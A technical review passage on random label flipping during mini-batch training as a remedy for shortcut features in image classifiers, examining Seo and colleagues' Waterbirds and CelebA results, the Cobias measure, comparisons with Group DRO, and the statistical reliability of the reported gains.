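# Random label flips during mini-batch training as a remedy for spurious correlations in image classifiers

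## Shortcut features and random label flips in each mini-batch

Random label flipping is a technique for training image classifiers. In each small batch of training images, it replaces a random share of the correct labels with wrong ones. It makes a new random selection each time, so an image with a wrong label in one pass usually has its correct label in the next. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the technique as a general guard against overfitting. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2022) applied it more narrowly, as a remedy for spurious correlations.

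A spurious correlation is a link between an image attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. For example, most photographs of ducks and gulls show water, while most photographs of woodpeckers do not. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting water and ignoring the bird. If it does, the background is a shortcut feature, while the bird's shape, which defines the class, is the core feature. A classifier that relies on this shortcut can misclassify a duck on a lawn.

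### How a classifier comes to rely on the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only about 240 of the 4,795 images have mismatched backgrounds.

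Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters θ that minimise the mean loss over the training set:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for image xᵢ, yᵢ is the label, and the loss ℓ is large when the classifier gives the label a low probability. Nothing in the formula refers to backgrounds. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right, which greatly lowers the mean loss. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation that when an attribute is closely correlated with the label, ERM produces a classifier that relies on the attribute if it is easier to learn. In this example, a stretch of blue is easier to learn than the outline of a gull.

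At each step, the program draws a mini-batch of, say, 128 images and makes a small change to the parameters to lower the loss on those images, instead of computing the mean over the whole training set. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The learning rate sets the size of each change, and one pass through the training set is an epoch. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) suggests that mini-batches may help against spurious correlations: if a few dog photographs happen to show huskies in snow, a batch without any of them does nothing to strengthen the link between "dog" and "snow". In Waterbirds, the spurious correlation is too common for this to help, since about 120 of the 128 birds in a typical batch stand on the matching background. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land, so a batch holds 1.5 of them on average, and roughly one batch in five holds none.

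In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the network learned the shortcut first. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, which had already been trained on other photographs. After one epoch of ERM it classified 93.8% of test images correctly on average, but only 6.7% in its worst group. Answering "landbird" every time would score about 77%, so the network had learned to recognise waterbirds, provided they were on water. After 300 epochs its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, even though it now classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. At least part of that perfect training score must therefore come from memorisation, which means fitting individual training images through details that do not carry over to new images.

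LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a version of this for a two-layer network. In their artificial data, the label depends on whether two coordinates agree, and neither one alone predicts it. This agreement is the core feature. The shortcut is a single coordinate that matches the label most of the time. SGD learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Later updates depend on each image's margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for the other class. Under the logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, an image with margin m moves the parameters in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.02 at m = 4. Once the shortcut produces a large margin on most images, they hardly move the parameters, and the learned core feature stays small.

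The proof covers an extreme case, in which the share of images that contradict the shortcut shrinks towards zero as the input grows, and accuracy on those images tends to zero too. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence of a milder effect, in which the network eventually learns the core feature as well, without forgetting the shortcut. This milder effect looks more like the 60% on Waterbirds.

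### Groups and three measures of accuracy

A group is the set of all images that share one label and one value of the shortcut attribute. Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are minority groups, meaning groups in which the shortcut points to the wrong label.

Average accuracy is accuracy over all test images, so large groups dominate it. Unbiased accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, with each group counted equally. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The table below shows all three for two invented classifiers on an invented test set of 1,000 images.

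| Group | Test images | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 99% (693 right) | 95% (665 right) |
| Waterbirds on water | 240 | 95% (228 right) | 90% (216 right) |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 75% (30 right) | 90% (36 right) |
| Waterbirds on land | 20 | 50% (10 right) | 80% (16 right) |
| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 961/1,000 = 96.1% | 933/1,000 = 93.3% |
| Unbiased accuracy | | (99 + 95 + 75 + 50)/4 = 79.75% | (95 + 90 + 90 + 80)/4 = 88.75% |
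| Worst-group accuracy | | 50% | 80% |

Someone who looked only at average accuracy would choose A, even though it does no better than chance on waterbirds on land, because the 20 images in that group can change the average by at most two points. If average accuracy is the goal, it makes sense for a classifier to rely on the background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) makes the same point for simpler regression models. When a shortcut is easier or more strongly correlated, the fitted model relies on it more, and the loss on ordinary test data goes down.

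In the Waterbirds test set, the images of each bird type are split evenly between the two backgrounds, because Sagawa and colleagues wanted enough images of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. They therefore compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Skipping the weighting gives a very different average for the same classifier, which matters when comparing studies. With the same mix of birds but evenly split backgrounds, classifier A's average accuracy would be 83.2% instead of 96.1%.

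### Three benchmarks, and training with group labels

Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from a few datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still evaluates on the three datasets listed here.

| Benchmark | Label | Shortcut attribute | Training images | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
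| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| Colored MNIST | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | red or green ink | 60,000 | about 4,500 (7.5%) |

Blond men make up a small share of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, but there are 25 times as many of them as waterbirds on land, which makes CelebA the more reliable of the two photographic benchmarks. It is less clear that its shortcut, gender, is easier to learn from a portrait than hair colour. Qiao and Low (2024) suggest in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that it could be harder.

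Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made from handwritten digits for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They gave one label to the digits 0–4 and another to 5–9, flipped each label with probability 0.25, and then coloured most digits to match the resulting label. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes two training sets of 30,000 images each, in which the colour disagrees with the label 20% and 10% of the time, and a test set in which it disagrees 90% of the time. The two minority groups therefore contain 9,000 training images in total. The description in *Fishr* (2021) implies a smaller version with 50,000 training images, where each minority group would have about 3,750.

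The images are coloured after the labels are flipped, so the flips weaken only the link between shape and label. Colour matches the label in 85% of the training images and shape in 75%, so colour, the shortcut, is both easier to learn and more predictive than shape. A classifier that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75%.

The best-known remedy uses the groups during training. Group DRO (the letters stand for distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the mean loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

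max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n_g images in group g

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each image's effect on the parameters by its group's weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that this does little for a network that fits the training set perfectly, because such a network has almost no loss in any group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was then 41.1% with both Group DRO and ERM. Group DRO helps more under strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large parameters, or early stopping). After a search over such settings, its worst-group accuracy reached 88.9% on CelebA, against 47.8% for ERM, and 91.4% on Waterbirds, against 63.7%. Average accuracy fell by 2 points on CelebA and 3.5 on Waterbirds.

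Group DRO needs group labels, though, so someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on the background and then record the background of every training image.

### The flipping procedure

Random flips need neither. The whole method is a few extra lines in the ordinary training loop:

```
input: images x with true labels y, number of classes K, noise rate ρ

for each epoch:
    for each mini-batch:
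        for each (x, y) in the mini-batch:
            with probability ρ:
                ỹ ← one of the K − 1 wrong classes, all equally likely
            otherwise:
                ỹ ← y
        compute the mean loss of the classifier on the pairs (x, ỹ)
        update the parameters
        discard every ỹ
```

The noise rate ρ is the probability that a label gives way to a different class. For an image with true label y, the label used in training follows

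P(ỹ = k) = ρ/(K − 1) for each wrong class k, and P(ỹ = y) = 1 − ρ.

With two classes and ρ = 0.2, a mini-batch of 256 images has about 51 wrong labels in it. With nine classes and the same ρ, each of the eight wrong classes has a probability of 0.025. The program never looks at the picture when it decides what to flip, so minority and majority images are equally likely to get a wrong label. At test time the labels are the true ones. (Measuring worst-group accuracy still takes group labels on the test images, even when training does without them.)

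Seo and colleagues state the rule in this form. Xie and colleagues use another convention, and it is easy to trip over, since both papers call their number the noise rate. In DisturbLabel, the program selects each image with probability α and then draws its label from all K classes, including the true one. A handwritten 3 can come up for disturbance and remain a 3. Each wrong class therefore has probability α/K, and the true class has 1 − α(K − 1)/K, which gives the conversion

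ρ = α(K − 1)/K.

With two classes, α = 0.4 is the same as ρ = 0.2. With ten classes the two rates are closer, and α = 0.1 corresponds to ρ = 0.09. At α = 1 the labels are assigned purely at random, so they carry no information when ρ = (K − 1)/K. For two classes that is ρ = 0.5, and any higher rate would train the classifier to predict the wrong class.

### Fresh and fixed label noise

With fresh label noise, the program redraws an image's random label flip each time the image appears in a batch, as in the loop above. With fixed label noise, it draws the flips once before training and keeps them throughout.

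If a model trains for 50 epochs at ρ = 0.2 with fresh noise, the duck on the lawn should appear about 40 times as a waterbird and 10 times as a landbird. Those counts typically vary by about three, but the probability that an image gets the wrong label in at least half of its appearances is around two in a million. The true label is therefore the most common one for practically every image. With fixed noise, the duck keeps the same label, right or wrong, in all 50 epochs. One image in five has the wrong label throughout training, which on Waterbirds means some 960 images.

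(The counts assume that each image appears once per epoch. Seo and colleagues resampled their data to even out the class sizes, so some images came up more often than others, but resampling does not change the expected share of wrong labels.)

Fixed label flips and flips redrawn in each mini-batch are indistinguishable within a single epoch. In either case, about 11 of the 56 waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", which agrees with their background, and around 700 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird". Fixed flips mislabel the same images in every epoch, so a large network can lower its training loss by memorising those images one at a time. When the flips are redrawn, the errors move to other images in every epoch, leaving no lasting set to memorise.

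Papers tend to use "label noise" for both fixed wrong labels and labels flipped at random in each mini-batch, so it helps to check which one an experiment used. The 25% of flipped labels in Colored MNIST are fixed. So are mistakes in a dataset's original annotation, such as those in Waterbirds, which now has a version with corrected labels. Qiao and Low also used fixed noise, which they added to a copy of the dataset before training, and found that it made ERM rely more on the shortcut.

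## The direct test on face and bird images

Seo and colleagues introduced the claim that fresh label noise weakens shortcuts in 2022 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. Their experiments are the only direct test of the claim found so far. Label flips are a small part of their paper, which is mostly about a new measure of how much a network's internal features reflect the shortcut attribute, and a training penalty based on that measure. They use the measure to evaluate the flips and compare the flips with the penalty.

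### The training set-up and the seven tests

Every classifier started as a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues used. Seo and colleagues trained each classifier for another 50 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 256 images, using Adam, a form of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. They set the noise rate ρ to 0.1 on Waterbirds and 0.2 elsewhere. Weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero, was 0.01 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 elsewhere.

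All the methods in the comparison, including ERM, also resampled the training images by class. Only 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond, and an ordinary batch of 256 has about two blond men. If resampling makes blond and non-blond people equally common, that number rises to about seven. Resampling therefore already gives the ERM baseline some help with its rarest group, and any gain from the flips is in addition to that.

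Three of the seven tests use CelebA, with gender as the shortcut attribute and blond hair, pale skin or smiling as the label. The fourth uses Waterbirds. The fifth uses FairFace, which contains 108,501 face photographs with a roughly even mix of races. In this test, the label is one of nine age brackets and the shortcut attribute is one of seven race categories. This makes 63 groups.

The last two tests return to hair colour but change the kind of person between training and testing. In one, the classifier trains only on older people and is tested only on young ones. In the other, it trains on slim people and is tested on chubby ones (the attribute names are CelebA's). The mix of groups also changes, so a shortcut that worked in training may work much less well in the test.

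### Cobias, a measure of what the features contain

Seo and colleagues distrust worst-group accuracy as a measure of bias. To show why, they took a network trained on hair colour, froze all but its last layer, and refitted that layer with class resampling. Worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points and unbiased accuracy by 8.

The frozen part of the network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, the features F, and the last layer turns those numbers into an answer. Refitting the last layer left F unchanged, so F held as much information about gender as before. A good worst-group accuracy therefore can't show that a network has stopped encoding the shortcut attribute, because the last layer may only be weighing the features differently.

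Their alternative is to measure F directly. The natural tool is mutual information,

I(F;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|F),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the shortcut attribute Z and H(Z|F) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the features. Used on its own, though, it would count against a network that had done nothing wrong. About 94% of the blond people in CelebA's training set are women, so features that encoded hair colour and nothing else would still help someone guess gender. The remedy is to hold the label Y fixed:

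Cobias = I(F;Z|Y) = I(F;Z,Y) − I(F;Y).

For hair colour, this is how much the features help guess gender among people with the same hair colour. Cobias is zero if they don't help. It can't exceed H(Z|Y), the uncertainty about gender that remains once hair colour is known. With natural logarithms, that maximum is about 0.63 for hair colour on the CelebA test images and 0.69 on the Waterbirds test images.

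Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long lists of continuous numbers, so Seo and colleagues train an additional network to tell true pairs of features and attributes from shuffled pairs. How well it does this gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Cobias is the difference between two such estimates, and because each is only a lower bound, the difference can be too high or too low. Cobias could also fall because the flips made the information harder for the additional network to extract, even though the information is still there.

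### Results with and without flips

| Test (label, shortcut attribute) | Cobias, ERM | Cobias, ERM with flips | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, ERM with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, gender | 0.435 | 0.286 | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Pale skin, gender | 0.387 | 0.192 | 59.6% | 73.8% |
| Smiling, gender | 0.126 | 0.017 | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds | 0.482 | 0.413 | 52.3% | 58.2% |
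| FairFace (age, race) | 0.019 | 0.017 | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| Hair colour, old to young | 0.432 | 0.367 | 43.5% | 68.3% |
| Hair colour, slim to chubby | 0.234 | 0.107 | 29.5% | 54.5% |

Cobias falls and worst-group accuracy rises in all seven tests, with no group labels used in training. On hair colour, Cobias falls from about 70% of its maximum to about 46%, and worst-group accuracy rises by 13.7 points. The gain in accuracy on pale skin is about the same. The two tests with a change of population show the largest gains, about 25 points each.

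The gain on Waterbirds is much smaller, at 5.9 points, and Cobias falls only from about 70% of its maximum to 60%. Seo and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset's small size. They also used half the noise rate on it, and its shortcut is much stronger than the one in CelebA, where women also make up about half of the people without blond hair.

Smiling is a useful check because there is hardly any shortcut to remove. ERM already gets 88.6% accuracy in its worst group, and label flips leave that unchanged, yet Cobias drops by 87%. Apparently Cobias can fall a long way without any visible change in worst-group accuracy, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

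FairFace adds little evidence because accuracy on the worst of its 63 groups stays below 19% with or without flips, while random guessing among the nine age brackets would be right 11% of the time. Its Cobias of 0.019 is also odd. The maximum for seven race categories is near 1.9, so this value would mean the features contain practically no information about race. Seo and colleagues attribute it to the dataset's balanced mix of races, but a network trained on balanced data can still encode what a face looks like, and the estimator may have missed that information.

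They also plotted the features of blond test images in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other. Men and women are visibly apart after ERM but mixed together after training with flips. This fits the drop in Cobias, though t-SNE plots distort distances and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The paper's explanation is that label noise disturbs a spurious correlation more easily than a causal one. Part of this comes from Xie and colleagues, who describe training with random flips as an implicit average over a huge number of networks, each with its own set of labels. On this view, whatever predicts the label under all those label sets survives the averaging. No experiment in the paper tests the explanation separately from the result.

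### Flips against methods that use the shortcut attribute

Seo and colleagues call the training penalty in the same paper a bias regulariser. It adds an estimate of Cobias, multiplied by 5, to the ordinary loss. Training alternates between the estimating network, which learns to detect gender in the classifier's features, and the classifier, which learns features in which gender is harder to detect. Like Group DRO, this method requires the shortcut attribute of every training image. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the methods that use this information and repeats the flips-only result for comparison.

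| Test | ERM with flips | ERM with regulariser | Group DRO | Group DRO with flips | Group DRO with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 66.9% | 67.4% | 77.6% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| Pale skin | 73.8% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Smiling | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| FairFace | 18.6% | 18.5% | 18.8% | 16.8% | 19.3% |
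| Old to young | 68.3% | 79.7% | 68.1% | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Slim to chubby | 54.5% | 54.2% | 67.6% | 64.2% | 69.7% |

Label flips do surprisingly well for a method that uses so little information. When added to ERM, they match the regulariser on hair colour and beat it by five points on pale skin. They also match Group DRO in the old-to-young test, but trail both supervised methods by 14 points on Waterbirds.

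Adding flips to Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy in four tests and lowers it in three: Waterbirds (72.4% to 70.6%), FairFace (18.8% to 16.8%) and slim to chubby (67.6% to 64.2%). The regulariser raises it in all seven. The three drops are small, and unbiased accuracy rose slightly in all three cases, so the drops may well be due to chance. Even so, they don't support the idea that flips can be added to any other remedy without a drawback.

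Cobias fell in all three of those cases too. Elsewhere in the paper, lower Cobias also does not always come with higher worst-group accuracy. On pale skin, the regulariser has a Cobias of 0.066, compared with 0.192 for flips, but its worst-group accuracy is lower. On hair colour, group DRO's Cobias of 0.409 is hardly better than ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy is more than 24 points higher. Raising the regulariser's weight from 5 to 10 cuts Cobias from 0.111 to 0.046 but also lowers worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 65.6%.

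Seo and colleagues read the Group DRO result as a sign that Group DRO adjusts the last layer and leaves biased features in place. That reading seems plausible, and it supports their view that accuracy alone can't reveal what the features contain. They also found that a version of the regulariser that acts on the classifier's final scores did worse than the one that acts on the features (62.7% against 67.4% on hair colour), which further supports their position. But someone who wants fewer mistakes on blond men should care mainly about the accuracy column, because features that encode gender don't matter for that purpose if the last layer ignores them.

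### Chance and small test groups

The paper gives neither the number of runs nor any error bars, which matters more because the smallest test groups have few images. Both *ExMap* (2024) and *HSFM* (2026) list 180 blond men in CelebA's test set. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3.7 points for ERM's 53.2% and 3.5 points for the 66.9% with flips. If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 5.1 points, and the 13.7-point gain is 2.7 times that. The comparison is probably a little more precise, since both classifiers were tested on the same 180 photographs.

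Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of correctly classified men, since 95 of 180 is 52.8% and 96 is 53.3%. The figures are therefore probably averages over several runs or epochs, but the paper doesn't describe any averaging.

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports that the Waterbirds test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land. If that is the worst group, as it usually is, the gain of 5.9 points is about twice its standard error. This suggests that the gain is real, but the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. The loss of 1.8 points when flips are added to Group DRO could easily be due to chance.

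The slim-to-chubby results are the least reliable. *SwordBench* (2026) reports 1,058 chubby people in CelebA's test set, about 88% of them men. If chubby men are blond as often as other men, only about 22 of them are blond. One photograph would then change the group's accuracy by 4.5 points, and the standard error would be around 10 points. The rise from 29.5% to 54.5% could still be real, but the drop from 67.6% to 64.2% under Group DRO would be smaller than the change from one photograph.

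### Other results for the same baselines

Variation between training runs is harder to judge from the 2022 paper alone, but the same three researchers ran very similar experiments, three times each, for a different remedy. In *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, Seo, Lee and Han (2021) also used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 with Adam and the same learning rate and batch size. They trained for 100 epochs instead of 50, lowered the learning rate gradually, and set weight decay to 0.01 on both CelebA and Waterbirds.

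The paper's appendix includes a run on CelebA in which each image's weight depends on the size of its class, an approach similar in aim to the resampling in the 2022 baseline. On hair colour, this run gave a worst-group accuracy of 53.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs, so the 2022 baseline of 53.2% is about what we would expect. The 66.9% with flips is more than four standard deviations higher, which makes hair colour the paper's strongest evidence for flips.

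On pale skin, however, the flips did worse than an earlier baseline from the same researchers. In the 2021 experiments, class weighting alone, with neither flips nor group labels, reached 85.4%. In 2022, ERM with class resampling reached 59.6%, and flips raised it to 73.8%, still almost 12 points lower. The same happened on Waterbirds, where plain ERM scored 62.4% in 2021, while ERM with resampling scored 52.3% in 2022, or 58.2% with flips. In both cases, modest changes to the training set-up made more difference than the flips did.

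The Group DRO baselines look weak too. This table compares worst-group accuracy across four studies, with hair colour as the CelebA task.

| Study | Network | ERM, CelebA | ERM, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA | Group DRO, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 63.7% | 88.9% | 91.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-50 | 79.7% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
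| Seo and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 | 41.0% | 62.4% | 87.9% | 80.8% |
| Seo and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-18 | 53.2% | 52.3% | 77.6% | 72.4% |
| The same, with flips | ResNet-18 | 66.9% | 58.2% | 84.0% | 70.6% |

A smaller network can't explain the 77.6% on CelebA, because the 2021 experiments reached 87.9% with the same ResNet-18. Weight decay is a better candidate. Group DRO needs strong regularisation to work well, as Sagawa and colleagues found, and the 2022 experiments used a hundredth of the 2021 weight decay on CelebA. If that is the cause, flips may have helped Group DRO on hair colour by supplying regularisation that a larger weight decay would have supplied anyway. Group DRO with flips still falls short of what Group DRO alone achieved a year earlier. (On Waterbirds the weight decay was the same in both years, so the eight-point gap there must have some other cause, perhaps the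 shorter training.)

The second row of the table comes from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021). They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. With this tuning, ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA without any flips, and balancing the classes raised it to 82.9%. Nobody has tested whether flips would improve a baseline this good.

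That kind of tuning, however, requires group labels on the validation images. When Idrissi and colleagues chose their settings by average accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across two image datasets and two text datasets. Someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't tune for the worst group, so a mediocre ERM baseline is realistic for them. But the flips had some help of this kind too. The main noise rate of 0.2 was the best of those Seo and colleagues tried on hair colour, and they seem to have compared the rates on the same test images they used for the main results.

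The 2021 paper also includes a competing method that needs no group labels in training. Seo and colleagues first train an ordinary network, group the images of each class into clusters with similar features, and then train a new network, giving more weight to small clusters with high loss. Worst-group accuracy was 82.5% on hair colour, 88.6% on pale skin and 71.4% on Waterbirds, at least 13 points higher than with label flips in each case. Flipping labels takes less computation, since it needs only one training run.

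### A shift towards the rare class

The hair-colour result has another possible explanation, which Seo and colleagues raise about other methods. Besides the 180 blond men, CelebA's test set has 2,480 blond women and 17,302 people without blond hair. Given these counts, the paper's worst-group, unbiased and average accuracies (the average fell by 1.3 points) are consistent only if flips also raised accuracy on blond women, from roughly 90% to at least 95%, and lowered it on people without blond hair, from about 96% to 94%.

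So the classifier seems to have predicted "blond" more often for women as well as men. That alone would produce some of the gain on blond men, even if the features hadn't changed. Similarly, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points with the same features. The lower Cobias suggests that the features changed as well, but the paper doesn't separate the two effects. A simple way to separate them would be to take the networks trained with and without flips, refit the last layer of each on the same balanced data, and see whether a gap remains.

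This calculation assumes that blond men are the worst group and that all three accuracies come from the same classifier. The second assumption may be wrong. The paper also gives an "equalized opportunity difference" of 0.48 for ERM on hair colour, which usually means the gap between men and women in the share of blond people that the classifier gets right. With blond men at 53.2%, that gap would put blond women at 101%, which is impossible. Either the paper uses an unusual definition or the columns don't all describe the same classifier.

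### The missing control and the missing reruns

The most informative experiment that Seo and colleagues left out is label smoothing, which replaces the hard label with fixed probabilities that give the other classes a small share. A blond man's label would be 80% "blond" and 20% "not blond" in every epoch. Flips with ρ = 0.2 give him the same label on average, but his label in each batch is random. If label smoothing produced the same gain, the softer labels would explain it and the randomness would be irrelevant. Runs with fixed flips would also have been valuable, because they would show whether the method works because the flips are redrawn.

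No one seems to have repeated the test. Searches of arXiv found no later paper that reruns the method, although a search through the paper's citations might still find one. They also found no test on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or on CLIP-style models, which learn by matching photographs with captions. All the direct evidence therefore comes from one small convolutional network. The closest recent work, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), treats wrong labels as a problem and flips training labels to test how well a method copes with them.

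## The cost in accuracy on correctly labelled images

Researchers first used random label flips to raise ordinary test accuracy, and more than one group has tested them for that purpose. Xie and colleagues started with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and LeNet, a small convolutional network. They also trained on a tenth and a hundredth of the training images with the same number of parameter updates, so the network saw each image 10 or 100 times as often.

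| Training images | Test error without flips | Test error with flips | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.86% | 0.66% | 23% |
| 6,000 | 2.83% | 1.89% | 33% |
| 600 | 10.92% | 6.38% | 42% |

The flips help most when images are scarce and repetition makes them easy to memorise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, LeNet's error fell from 22.5% to 20.3%, and a larger network's from 11.2% to 9.8%. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each update, did slightly better in both cases. The gain on ImageNet was only 0.3 points, and Xie and colleagues had also weakened the dropout in that run, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the flips.

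They also varied the noise rate α. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, rates of 10% and 20% gave higher accuracy than training without flips. At 50%, the network learned much more slowly and ended up less accurate than at the lower rates. With ten classes, these values correspond to ρ = 0.09, 0.18 and 0.45. LeNet still got below 2% error on MNIST at α = 90%, because the true label comes up 19% of the time and each wrong one only 9%.

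### Why flips might reduce overfitting

Xie and colleagues explain the gain as an implicit ensemble. With 60,000 images and ten classes, there are 10^60,000 possible sets of labels, and each update uses labels from a newly drawn set. Because the parameters carry over between updates, they regard the run as training a vast number of networks with shared weights, each on its own noisy labels. Dropout can be interpreted similarly, as training many network structures on one set of labels.

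The comparison to an ensemble is more an analogy than a tested mechanism. A real ensemble averages the predictions of separate networks, whereas training with flips produces one network. The idea could be tested directly by training ten networks on ten fixed sets of noisy labels, averaging their predictions, and checking whether the gain is similar, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

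Xie and colleagues included a soft-label control, which the shortcut study lacks. They trained LeNet with fixed label probabilities equal to the average of the flipped labels. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training, while random flips clearly improved accuracy. So the randomness itself seems to reduce overfitting, at least in a small network, but this control doesn't test whether it also reduces reliance on shortcuts.

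### Later results with a ResNet-18

Kim, Lukashonak and colleagues (2021) repeated the method on six datasets, with five runs each, in *Disturbing Target Values for Neural Network Regularization*. Their LeNet result on MNIST is almost identical to the original, with error falling from 0.86% to 0.64%. With a ResNet-18, error on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.15% to 7.99%, which is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.4 points). Error on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, fell from 30.6% to 28.0% with the same network. They tuned α separately for each dataset and describe only training and test images, so the comparison may slightly favour the flips.

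Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, found a larger gain with the same network on CIFAR-10. Flip rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 each raised test accuracy by around 1.5 points. But they trained without weight decay or momentum (which carries part of each parameter change into the next), and most people would use both. Kim and colleagues used momentum and an initial learning rate a hundredth as large. The two results are compatible if flips help mainly when the rest of the training set-up leaves room for improvement.

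A low noise rate did not noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy in any of these experiments. This makes the losses in the shortcut study more interesting, because training with 10% or 20% wrong labels does not necessarily cause such losses.

### Average accuracy in the shortcut study

Seo and colleagues report average accuracy for all seven of their tests. The last column shows how the flips changed unbiased accuracy.

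| Test | Average, ERM | Average, ERM with flips | Change in average | Change in unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 95.1% | 93.8% | −1.3 | +3.7 |
| Pale skin | 95.5% | 94.7% | −0.8 | +4.9 |
| Smiling | 92.5% | 92.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 83.1% | −0.5 | +1.6 |
| FairFace | 52.1% | 53.2% | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Old to young | 93.8% | 93.9% | +0.1 | +6.6 |
| Slim to chubby | 98.1% | 97.9% | −0.2 | +7.1 |

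Only the losses on hair colour and pale skin are clearly larger than the sampling error of the test set. With 19,962 test images, the difference between two accuracies near 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. On Waterbirds it is about 0.7 points, so the loss of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. (Variation between training runs would come on top of this.)

Hair colour is the most useful case to work through. Blond men make up 180 of the 19,962 test images, or 0.9%. A gain of 13.7 points in that group therefore raises the average by

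0.009 × 13.7 ≈ 0.12 points.

The average still fell by 1.3 points, so the other three groups together must have lost about 1.4 points. The classifier labels about 25 more blond men correctly, but about 285 fewer people in the rest of the test set.

That second number combines gains and losses. If the paper's three accuracies describe the same classifier, its shift towards predicting "blond" corrects roughly 125 mistakes on blond women and adds about 400 on people without blond hair. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and average accuracy counts all mistakes equally.

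Other methods achieved similar or larger gains in worst-group accuracy on hair colour while losing less average accuracy. The bias regulariser almost matched the flips' worst-group accuracy with an average of 94.5%, and Group DRO far exceeded it with an average of 94.2%. However, both methods use the gender of every person in the training set. Adding flips to Group DRO lowered its average accuracy on hair colour by another 0.7 points. In the other six tests, the change in average accuracy ranged from −1.0 points (Waterbirds) to +1.0 (FairFace).

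### Why giving up a shortcut costs accuracy

In the CelebA test set, 20% of the women are blond, but only 2.3% of the men. As *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) points out, the training, validation and test sets all have this imbalance, so gender remains a useful clue to hair colour at test time.

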